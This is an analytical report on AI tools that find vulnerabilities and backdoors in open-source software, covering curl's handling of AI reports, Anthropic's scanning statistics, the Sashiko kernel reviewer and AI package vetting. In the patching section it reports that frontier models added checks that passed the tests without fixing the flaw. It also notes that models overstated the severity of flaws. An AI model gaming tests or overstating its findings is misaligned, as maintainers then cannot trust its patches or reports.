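| Udeshi and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Changed functions in compiled updates | 64% | About 4% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues, Lily | Single commits, by running them | 90% | 0.2% |
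| Kokkonis and colleagues, Lily | Releases, by running them | 83% | 4.3% |
| Quesma, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
| Quesma, GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | Whole compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Wyss and colleagues | Shortened npm updates | 100% | 0.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Python | Extracts from packages | 97% | About 4% |

Some of the high scores may partly reflect memorization. Wyss and colleagues took their 46 malicious updates from well-documented past attacks, and Zhao and colleagues used public collections of malware. The models' training data may have included the same code or articles about it. Newer test sets reduce this risk. *CASHEWS* (2026), for example, uses npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026.

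Grabowski and colleagues avoided the problem by writing new backdoors, but they have since put the tasks online, so a high score from a future model would be harder to interpret. It does no harm if a model already knows the legitimate code of a project like dnsmasq, because a real reviewer using the same model would have the same advantage.

The planted code was also mostly cruder than what a patient attacker would write. Udeshi and colleagues added each piece of malware as one extra source file, and ransomware stands out in a compression program. Attackers who wrote the older npm malware had no reason to expect a language model to read it. The group that designed Lily also created the ten synthetic backdoors in its test. The group was open about this and about how few real samples exist, but a tool tends to do well on examples its designers had in mind. None of these three test sets seems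 to include a planted weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. Their detection rates are therefore probably higher than the same tools would achieve against someone like Jia Tan, though stronger models may since have made up some of the difference.

The test sets also contain far more malware than is realistic. Malware made up 75% of the updates in Udeshi's, and CASHEWS started from an even split. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 safe packages for every malicious one, but they used ten for every malicious one because a realistic mix would have cost too much. Even the 73-to-one ratio overstates the danger in established software, because it counts every malicious package on record, and most of those were never part of a project anybody relied on.

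*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial on live uploads, which avoids this problem. The detector scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages, roughly one upload in a thousand, and raised two false alarms. Nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed. A person could easily check four or five alarms a day, but there were so few only because the researchers had tuned the detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At the 4% rate of several tests in the table, the same uploads would have produced about 100 false alarms a day.

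## Results from AI vulnerability scans of working projects

When AI scans a working project, nobody knows in advance what it should find, unlike in tests where researchers plant the code themselves. Maintainers have to check each finding, and their verdicts are the only measure of how well the AI did. These scans look for accidental flaws, not backdoors. The fullest public record is about curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about both good and bad results.

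Stenberg roughly estimates that curl runs in 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. Its 176,000 lines of C had already been through years of fuzzing and several paid audits, so curl's scan results are probably a poor guide to what a first scan would find elsewhere. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he expects any project that has never used the new AI tools would find a huge number of flaws with them.

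### From worthless reports to a flood of good ones

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team of seven experienced maintainers handled three or four reports a week in September 2025. They closed most of them quickly because there was no security problem, and only a small fraction described a real vulnerability. But assessing a report could take hours to several days, usually for several members of the team.

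Some people were sending in reports that an AI model had made up. At the start of 2026, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, Stenberg was still complaining about "shitty reports", and the curl project ended its bug bounty, which had paid for valid reports. A reward encourages people to send in guesses because they lose almost nothing if a guess is wrong, though the team may spend hours on it.

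In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that worthless vulnerability reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. He described the high volume of good reports as a much harder problem than the worthless ones had been.

By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. A language with automatic memory checks would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Fuzzing is best at finding memory errors, so the AI tools were probably finding many vulnerabilities that years of fuzzing could not. Stenberg explains that, unlike older analysis tools, a language model can detect when code contradicts its own comments or an internet protocol's specification, or misuses another project's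 library.

### What the Mythos scan found in May

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software first. Alpha-Omega, the fund that handled access for open-source projects, offered it to Stenberg. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access scanned a recent commit in curl's repository for him.

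The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only the model had confirmed them. Stenberg and the security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one as a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, almost none of which were false alarms.

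Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was primarily marketing and said he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports the opposing view, that the result reflects curl's strength more than the model's limits. One scan can't show which view is right, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The first tools had easier bugs to find, as Stenberg acknowledges, so any later model would have looked worse.

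A fairer comparison came in August. On the 24th, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's tool, showed an empty list. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, then ran its own system on the code. The next day Stenberg posted a tally of 29 reports from Aisle and none from Mythos. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) lists six CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) among the results. The paper is Aisle's own account, but it reproduces Stenberg's posts.

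Three weeks later a researcher at Anthropic, using a new service called OSS Scanner, reported what Stenberg calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. It was a memory error that a malicious server could in principle have used to run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it, although Stenberg thought such an attack was unlikely to succeed. The curl team confirmed the error within hours and published the next release two weeks early, on 14 October, with fixes for twenty-two vulnerabilities.

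The May report had found no memory errors, though it listed the protocol involved among the areas it covered. So unless somebody introduced the flaw after May, the scan missed it. When one tool finds nothing, that is weak evidence that code is free of serious flaws, even if the tool is strong and the code is unusually good. If different searchers kept reporting the same flaws, that would suggest few were left, but in curl a new searcher has usually found something new.

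### Forty-five reports in one email

Anthropic opened OSS Scanner to projects on 8 October 2026. Projects that sign up get free scans and reports that no human has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to go further.

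Penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses, assessed 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit.

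curl signed up at the end of October, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. The model had rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. After several days, curl's maintainers had reached a first verdict on all of them, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sets out:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
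| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The last of these reports suggested a patch that would have replaced curl's correct code with a version containing the vulnerability the report warned about.

Of the 45 reports in this batch, 41 (91%) described real problems in the code, but only 5 (11%) described vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Among most reports to curl earlier in 2026, about 43% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this batch. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Part of the gap between reported and accepted vulnerabilities arises because curl has been raising its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, as so many reports describe combinations of options that nobody would use.

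Stenberg doesn't total the hours, but he describes a lot of work. He filed each report as a separate public issue, using a script and a lot of manual fiddling, and spread them over several days to spare the team. The maintainers then worked "fiercely" to reach a verdict on each one. For most fixes, someone had to work through an overlong report and write the patch, though a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the 41 problems were still open, and nobody had looked at another 23 ordinary bugs that came with them.

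The length of the reports annoyed Stenberg most. He also noted that most of the problems were theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them, and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But the same service found the serious flaw in September, so a project that leaves to avoid forty trivial reports could also miss the next important one.

curl can't simply ignore the trivial ones either. Stenberg explains that the CVE system has an appeals process, so if a project refuses an identifier to a genuine vulnerability, somebody else will issue one. Since 26 October curl has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help to assess and fix them. He describes this as a survival measure for maintainers who all feel overloaded. It gives attackers a slightly longer time to use a flaw before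 the fix ships, which is why curl still handles serious flaws in private.

### What became of Anthropic's other findings

Anthropic publishes running totals for all the open-source software that its models scan. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, 1,862 after that review and 3,225 without it. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629.

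A much lower number, 217 flaws marked fixed, has had more attention. Poireault (2026) reports it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, along with 4,866 more flaws that had gone to maintainers. Both figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the result a staggering failure.

*Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, compared the two counts. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of hashes that each represent one finding. The 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched but whose ledger entries were not changed to "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repairs, and may still be too low. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting because some maintainers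 fix flaws without announcing it. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its products.

The 629 patches covered only 12% of the reports maintainers had received, up from 6% in May, when Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports. VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled is based on the ledger, in which the number marked fixed rose by only 15 between September and November. Many of the reports were also too recent for a patch to be likely.

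VulnCheck has better support for its claim about duplicates. In the same two months, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic explained that many of its reported findings described the same bug as another of its findings, and it lowered its totals accordingly. So some maintainers had received reports of the same flaw from Anthropic more than once, in addition to those from other researchers.

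VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2%, partly because curl was rejecting so many reports at the time. The two results conflict less than they appear to, since Anthropic's figure counts every problem the firms judged to be real, including duplicates of known flaws and problems the maintainers won't fix because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. The firms also saw mainly findings that the models had rated high or critical, while curl's were nearly all low. The figure covers 17% of the candidates, and there is no good reason to assume it holds for the rest.

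Severity ratings are less reliable than the findings themselves. In a count quoted by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, so the rating is useless to them if nearly everything is rated urgent.

### Programmes that check before they report

Other organisations check the findings themselves. In Microsoft's MDASH system, several AI models work together to find flaws. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says some of the system's developers came from the team that won a US government competition for software that finds and patches bugs automatically. In a pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked private reports, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran,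 2026).

Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, the maintainers received one report for every twenty raw findings. Some of the other findings may have been duplicates or real bugs too minor to pass on, so this ratio doesn't measure precision. But it gives an idea of how many more reports six projects would have received without filtering.

A person validates every report that AI agents produce at GitHub's Security Lab, researcher Peter Stöckli says in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026). Before looking for flaws, the agents list a program's components, the places where outside data comes in, and what each part is meant to do. A function that runs commands, for example, may be the purpose of a library, and is a vulnerability only if running them is an unintended side effect. After validation, the researchers send each report from their own accounts,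 with a demonstration of the flaw, and help write and test the fix. Stöckli credits this with a 95% fix rate.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used server programs, prepared its scans with Mythos in a similar way. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scanning against a threat model, a reviewed description of what a project defends against, cost about a fifth less than scanning without one and spared maintainers findings that fell outside the model. Curl had already documented three of the five flaws in the May report on it, so those three might never have reached the security team if the scan had started from a threat model.

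In curl's own record, its best relationship is with Aisle, whose engineers used their tools on the project for about a year. They reported 35 flaws that became CVEs, more than any other group or individual, and wrote dozens of patches themselves. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) has only praise for them and mentions the skilled people behind the findings. Aisle's results may differ from OSS Scanner's less because of the models than because of who sorted the findings.

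Fix rates vary widely between programmes:

| Programme | Reports sent to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| Trail of Bits, August 2026 | 2,036 | 466 (23%) |
| KIberblick's own project | 120 | 80% |
| GitHub Security Lab | Number not given | 95% |

The Trail of Bits programme covers 70 codebases. It had 466 merged fixes and another 213 waiting for a maintainer to accept them. The remaining 1,357 reports had no fix listed, though people had closed some of these during triage. KIberblick runs a small AI search of 15 projects and checks every finding before reporting it.

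The table suggests that checking findings first leads to more fixes, and it probably does, but the programmes also differ in other ways. The two with the best rates are small or choose their findings carefully, so maintainers don't have to choose between hundreds of reports. A strong project can also cope with unchecked reports, as curl did when it dealt with 30 of 41 problems in two weeks. Checking first also moves the work to someone else. GitHub can pay researchers to deal with the false alarms of a limited programme. Anthropic, working with six outside firms, reviewed about 1,000 findings a month over the summer. At that pace it would need more than two years to get through the 28,000 or so candidates that nobody has checked or passed on, even if its models stopped finding new ones.

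### Why fixing is slower than finding

Finding flaws now depends mostly on computing power, so someone who wants to scan a hundred more projects can run a hundred more agents. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Part of triage has also become easier. Showing that a bug exists used to be one of the hard parts of a report, but Stenberg writes that good demonstrations now take a prompt or two. Someone still has to judge whether the bug matters, which depends on how people use the program and what the project has promised them. In the November batch, most of curl's corrections concerned this judgement, not whether a bug existed. Maintainers are best placed to make it, and each project has only a few.

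After a flaw is found, somebody has to fix it without breaking anything. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities under a variety of instructions. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does. The models often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and six difficult flaws are a small sample, so AI patching may already be better than this. But a patch that passes its tests and leaves the flaw open is worse than a correct patch that arrives late, and a maintainer can't tell them apart without careful reading.

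After writing a fix, the project still has to find out which versions had the flaw and publish an advisory. Stenberg describes an "army" of researchers who feed each newly announced fix to their models to look for mistakes in it or for similar flaws nearby. This improves the fixes but sends another round of reports to the same few people.

Delay makes duplicates more likely, because other researchers have more time to find the same flaws. Attackers can search for them too, which is the best argument for hurrying, but they don't seem to have used many of these flaws so far. VulnCheck knows of attacks using two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be hard to exploit or unimportant, in which case the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Or attackers may not have got to them yet, since many became public only recently.

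Money alone would help only partly. A fund can hire people to reproduce bugs, remove duplicates and shorten reports, and these jobs need little knowledge of the project. It is harder to have an outsider decide what the project should promise its users or accept responsibility for a change to its code.

### What a vulnerability scan leaves untested

These scans examine a project's source code at one point in time. The May scan of curl covered one commit in the repository. Its report lists the build system among the areas examined, but a scan like this would have missed the altered xz script, which was only in the release archive.

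OSS Scanner comes closer to regular review because its later scans check for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. But Pogorelec reports that how often it scans a project will depend on demand and on how widely the project is used. A scan may therefore come weeks after a release, when the new version is already on millions of machines.

The scans also look for a particular kind of problem. Stenberg observed that AI tools find new instances of known types of error, and that none had yet reported a new type. The vulnerabilities Anthropic has published fit this pattern. The largest group are writes past the end of a block of memory, and others let people bypass a login or insert commands into a database query. A scan for such errors could easily miss sabotage that doesn't resemble them.

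The methods that cut false alarms make this limit more serious. GitHub's agents and Apache's threat models start from what a program is supposed to do, and the project's own documentation is the natural source for that. This works for accidental flaws because honest maintainers describe their intentions truthfully. Someone checking a release for sabotage can't trust the description and would have to compare it with what the released program does.

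Users also learn little from a scan that finds nothing. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger is a hash of a document that names the commit in which a model found a flaw. The ledger has entries only for findings, so it doesn't show which versions a model examined without finding any. It also identifies source code, not the archive or compiled program that people install. Someone about to install curl 8.23.0 can look up the flaws that its developers have fixed, but not whether anyone outside the project has examined the file they are installing.

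## AI review of each patch, release and dependency in daily use

A few projects and companies have an AI model read every proposed change or new package as it arrives, instead of relying on one-off scans that someone has to decide to run. The largest example is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

### How Sashiko reviews a kernel patch

Developers propose Linux kernel changes by emailing patches to public mailing lists, where others comment before a maintainer accepts them. Since March 2026, an AI system called Sashiko has commented too. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced that Sashiko was using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Gushchin and colleagues built it at Google, which pays for the computing. The Linux Foundation owns the code, which is open source.

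The documentation for Sashiko describes eleven stages. In the first seven, the model reads the same patch with a different concern each time:

1. the purpose of the change and the soundness of its design
2. whether the code does what its description claims
3. errors in the order in which the code runs
4. memory and other resources that the code fails to release properly
5. parallel tasks that could interfere with each other
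6. security holes
7. mistakes in how a driver handles its hardware

The last four stages filter and report the results. Sashiko merges duplicates, compares the remaining concerns with those the model dismissed earlier, and keeps only the ones the code supports. It then tries to verify these and rates their severity. Finally, it writes an email in the style kernel developers use, with each comment next to the lines of code it refers to.

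The model also gets written guidance on each part of the kernel, based on prompts that the kernel developer Chris Mason began. It can read related commits and files as well as the patch, so reviews use many tokens (the word fragments that models process). One patch review shown in Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) used about 1.8 million input tokens to produce about 2,500 output tokens.

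The second stage could help against sabotage as well as mistakes, because it looks for side effects that the description leaves out. In xz, for example, a stray full stop switched off the sandbox. But the published tests of Sashiko use ordinary bugs, so they don't show how often it would notice a deliberate one.

### How many bugs it finds, and how often it is wrong

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced it. Gushchin used 1,000 recent fixes with such lines to test whether Sashiko would find the original bugs. It found 53% of them, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits better models, prompts and review stages for the improvement.

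Sashiko's documentation describes this result as in some sense above human level, because human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. The comparison is unfair because the sample contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, so they were bound to score zero. Bugs they caught before merging left no "Fixes:" line to count. The test supports the narrower but still impressive claim that Sashiko could have pointed out about half of the bugs that got past human review.

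False alarms are harder to measure, as Gushchin acknowledges, because someone has to judge each comment. According to the documentation, limited manual checks found a false-alarm rate "well within 20% range", and most of the false alarms were debatable rather than plainly wrong. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, said about 60% of reviews found actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management reviewer, replied that this figure was per review and that the rate per comment must be worse.

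In April 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) examined 466 comments from 204 reviews on the memory-management list, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of the reviews contained exactly one real bug and the rest contained none, only about a quarter of the comments would be right. That is a worst case, since many reviews presumably contained several real bugs, but it shows that Morton's figure could be true even if most of the comments were wrong.

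bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, wanted to know whether authors were receiving complaints about bugs they hadn't written. About 72% of the comments concerned the patch itself, and another 12% its interaction with existing code. Only 9% explicitly described older bugs. But these were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up more than a quarter of the comments on average. Hardly any comment appeared twice, so repetition was not the reason for the maintainers' frustration.

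Networking developers had a worse experience. Before Sashiko, they ran their own AI reviewer, built on Mason's prompts, on every submission. In February, Kicinski (2026), who maintains the networking code, estimated from internal graphs that about 13% of its reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting (*netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*). Kicinski was fairly pleased with it, especially because it found bugs in the rarely used code that handles errors. Networking maintainers also tried to screen its reviews before authors saw them.

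Two months later, Sashiko was reviewing the same patches. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, thought it seemed much better at spotting bugs, but reported that maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews. Most of the bugs Sashiko found were unrelated to the submission, and it often phrased possible problems as questions. Because the reviews were published immediately, some patch authors rushed to act on them and added incorrect suggestions to their patches.

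This doesn't fit well with bexelbie's 9%, but the two measure different things. bexelbie's scripts searched for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch", so they missed any old bug that Sashiko had not labelled as old. They also covered a different part of the kernel. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Gushchin (2026) planned to move old bugs out of patch reviews into a database for maintainers, but worried that nobody would then fix them.

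A modest error rate can be very tiring for maintainers because there are so many patches. The networking list receives about 150 on a working day. If each one got a review and 13% of the reviews were worthless, a maintainer would have to look at all 150 reviews to find the roughly 20 worthless ones.

AI review also gives different results each time. Kicinski explains that a model can generate endless possible problems and explores them in more or less random order, so an author who fixes everything may get new comments on the next version. While the networking bot was reviewing every submission, the average number of versions per patch series rose from 1.96 to 2.24. Some of that increase is beneficial, because it comes from catching more bugs.

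Human review has not grown to match. In the April figures, someone from a different company had reviewed only 42.9% of networking changes, the lowest share on record. Kicinski worries mainly that AI review might discourage people from taking part. The low share doesn't confirm this, because mailing list traffic was also 21% higher than in a comparable cycle the previous year, and many newcomers needed help.

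However, Sashiko also reads some code that people never read in full. Slides by Red Hat for the Netdev conference describe how reviewers used to handle new device drivers, which can run to tens of thousands of lines. They checked basic points such as locking but did not read every line, so the kernel could accept obvious bugs. Sashiko keeps reading past 10,000 lines, and although its reviews are noisy, such code often got no thorough review before.

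### Who has to check the comments

The dispute between Morton and Stoakes began with a proposal to require developers to respond to Sashiko's feedback on their memory-management patches, as described in LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Another argument followed in May over whether a bot may add the "Reviewed-by" tag, which records that someone has reviewed a patch. A developer in the thread *Stop false review statements* pointed out that the kernel's rules define the tag as a statement of opinion, and argued that a tool cannot have an opinion. The developer also complained about Sashiko's many false positives.

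Tso (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, compared Sashiko with an older automatic tester that Intel ran for the kernel at its own expense. That tester was closed source, but developers accepted it because its reports were useful and had little noise. The developers of ext4, a widely used file system, have decided to treat Sashiko the same way. The comparison fits the funding better than the reports, because a developer can check a failed test by rerunning it but has to reason through a model's comment to find out whether it is right.

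The best-known dispute came in July 2026, when developers on the kernel's media mailing list discussed connecting Sashiko to Patchwork, a system that tracks patches. According to the Russian-language news report *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* (2026), the developer Laurent Pinchart proposed that authors should receive Sashiko's comments only after a person had confirmed them. Maintainers who wanted AI reviews would do this checking. Gushchin objected that making it compulsory would defeat the purpose of helping overloaded maintainers.

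Linus Torvalds then wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who disagreed could start a separate version or leave. He also wrote that AI was clearly useful, though this might not have been so clear a year earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Torvalds settled whether the kernel would use AI tools, but Pinchart was mainly asking who should spend time on the tools' mistakes. Both sides had a point, since a maintainer who must confirm every comment saves little time, but sending unconfirmed comments to patch authors only moves that work to people who are often less able to do it. Kicinski's report of people adopting incorrect suggestions supports Pinchart. It may be reasonable to send unconfirmed comments to experienced developers and only confirmed ones to newcomers.

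In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) objects that contributors increasingly have to respond to Sashiko, whereas developers who dislike AI could previously choose not to use it. DeVault adds that a separate version of Linux is unrealistic because hardly anyone could maintain it. The essay also raises the environmental harm of AI, which the kernel's debate about usefulness leaves out.

Better guidance would prevent some errors, leaving fewer for people to check. *Citation Needed*, a conference proposal (Tabba, 2026), describes Sashiko confidently reporting bugs that depended on nonexistent hardware details. Such reports are so nearly plausible that they can be worse for a maintainer than a missed bug. Tabba blames thin guidance, which leaves the model to guess. Tabba wrote the guidance for two difficult areas and found that it helped catch real bugs, but one statement in it was wrong from the start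 and another became wrong when the code changed. Nobody is formally responsible for keeping the guidance correct. Tabba proposes naming an owner for each part, citing a source for each claim, and testing each rule on a real patch whose verdict is known.

### Reviewers that share a model

Sashiko is independent of most authors in the ordinary sense, because neither they nor their employers control what it reports. It is less independent for patches from Google, which made the most networking changes of any company in the April figures. It is also less independent when the author used Gemini to write the patch, because Gemini may overlook the kinds of mistakes in review that it tends to make when writing code.

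Different models seem to have different strengths. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Kicinski (2026) noted that Gemini easily caught misuse of the interface that lets devices read and write memory directly, while the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not. This was an offhand remark about models from early 2026, so their strengths have probably changed since. Gushchin agreed that, ideally, all the best models would review each patch and someone would combine the results.

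Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that Kicinski announced a budget for Meta's models in August, and that the Linux networking developers run several leading models on each patch to weed out problems that the models invent. In April, the prompts were using up the entire budget available then.

Using several models to remove false alarms can conflict with using them to find more bugs. If the system reports only bugs that two models find independently, it will drop those that only one can find, such as the memory-access errors that only Gemini detected. To avoid this, a second model would have to check the first one's finding instead of just looking for bugs itself.

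Outsiders will also find it harder to tell when a patch's author and reviewer used the same model. The kernel project had asked contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, and DeVault counted just over 1,200 commits with it between September 2025 and July 2026. According to Posch, the maintainers moved to drop the requirement in October.

### AI reviews in cargo-crev

Crev, the system for sharing signed reviews of Rust packages, had too few volunteers with time to read code. Version 0.27 of its tool, cargo-crev, lets an AI agent do the reading. The user chooses how many reviews to run. For each one, the agent picks a dependency from the user's project, compares the published package with its Git repository, then reads the code, including the build script, which runs on the developer's machine during compilation. The agent adds each draft review to a script that lets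 the user go through the drafts and sign them.

Each review has a field to record that a language model helped, and cargo-crev lets users ignore such reviews. This is sensible because users who distrust AI lose nothing, and others get reviews that would not otherwise exist. dpc.pw, the blog of Crev's author, argues that models are good at such quick checks because malicious code looks out of place in a small package. The tests on npm malware support that view for crude attacks, many of which a reader would expect to find in the build script.

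An ordinary program can compare the package with the repository, so a model is more useful for judging which differences are harmless.

Neither the number of AI reviews nor their error rate is known. The author reports producing "quite a few" while testing and invites readers to judge them. These used spare capacity on a personal Claude subscription, so they cost the author almost nothing extra. But signing a batch is so easy that a signature may only mean that somebody ran the tool. The first version also works only with Anthropic's Claude Code, so ten people who each sign an AI review of the same package may be passing on much the same opinion, even though they would appear as ten reviewers in a web of trust.

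### Vetting packages before a company uses them

Helsing, a European defence company, checks open-source packages before its engineers may use them. Its reason for using AI is that popularity and other statistics say little about the small research projects that AI engineers depend on, and that security experts can't read thousands of packages. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes the process:

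1. A small, cheap model trained on malware scans the package for suspicious patterns.
2. If it finds any, a large model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, examines the files.
3. If both consider the package malicious, an AI agent gathers background on its popularity, upkeep and origin.
4. A security engineer decides.

The policy excludes packages with backdoors, and also those that send usage data to unknown servers, contain home-made encryption, or download and run code from unverified sources.

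Helsing reports that this "massively" reduced review times, and that it found packages that collected unwanted data, loaded code from elsewhere, or had suspicious names that were probably imitations of popular packages. It gives no counts or error rates, and its published code samples are invented, modelled on real findings. Smaller open models produced too many false alarms in the second step.

The order of the steps saves money but limits what the process can catch. A malicious package that the small model passes never reaches the large model or the engineer. If the small model caught 90% of malicious packages and the large model caught 90% of those, the two together would catch 81%, and the engineer could not raise that figure. Helsing therefore tunes both models to flag uncertain cases and relies on the engineer to clear harmless packages.

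Helsing also plans to train the small model on the decisions of the later steps. That should cut false alarms, but it can't teach the small model much about the malicious packages it misses, because those never reach the later steps. Sending a random sample of passed packages to the large model would help with this and let Helsing estimate how many malicious packages it misses.

The method could work well for language registries and Linux distributions. Security companies already scan new npm packages automatically, and the live PyPI trial showed that a detector tuned to a low false alarm rate can leave a person only a few alarms a day to check. A distribution such as Debian is even better placed, because a package maintainer already handles each new version before users get it. An AI report on the differences between the archive, the repository and the previous version would give that maintainer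 somewhere to start.

### How close these come to routine review

The table compares the three deployments with the five conditions for routine review set out at the beginning.

| Condition | Sashiko | cargo-crev's AI reviews | Helsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release of a defined set | Every patch sent to the lists it covers, but not the finished release | Whichever dependencies users run it on | Packages that the company wants to use |
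| Before wide installation | Yes | Not necessarily | Before use inside the company |
| Outside reviewer | Outside the author's control, though kernel developers write its guidance | Yes | Yes |
| Published result for an exact file | Published, but for a patch | Published and signed, for a package version | Not published |
| Cost that somebody can keep up | Google pays for the model, but checking has overloaded maintainers | Volunteers' spare AI capacity | The company pays |

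Sashiko comes closest on coverage and timing, but it reviews patches on a mailing list. A maintainer can change a patch while merging it, and users don't install patches one at a time. An attacker who added code only to a release archive, as in xz, would avoid this kind of review.

cargo-crev deals with the files that people install, but nobody has promised to review any particular package. Helsing has a strong reason to check everything it uses and the staff to do it. Its results stay inside the company, though, so the next company that needs the same package has to start again.

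### What it would cost

The yearly cost of reviewing a set of packages with AI can be written as:

cost = packages × releases a year × (runs × price per run + findings × hours per finding × hourly pay)

Running the model several times is worthwhile because each run looks at different problems. Suppose 1,000 packages each have six releases a year, and each release gets three runs at $10 each and produces five findings that each take an hour to check. The runs would cost $180,000 a year. Checking the findings would take 30,000 hours, the work of about 17 full-time people, and cost $2.4 million at an assumed $80 an hour. The total would be about $2.6 million, and a free model would reduce it by only 7%.

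Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. Quesma's runs on compiled programs cost about $4.30 on average. Anthropic's 5,087 reports to 680 projects average about 7.5 per project, but they cover several months of scanning, not a single release. The assumed hour per finding is the least certain number. In 2025, a single vulnerability report could take several members of curl's team hours to handle, but they have since handled many trivial reports much faster. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

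| Change | Model runs | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | 30,000 hours, about 17 people |
| Each run costs $4.30 | $77,000 | 30,000 hours, about 17 people |
| 7.5 findings per release | $180,000 | 45,000 hours, about 26 people |
| Four hours per finding | $180,000 | 120,000 hours, about 69 people |
| Only alarms about possible backdoors, with 4% of releases wrongly flagged and a day spent on each | $180,000 | 1,920 hours, about one person |

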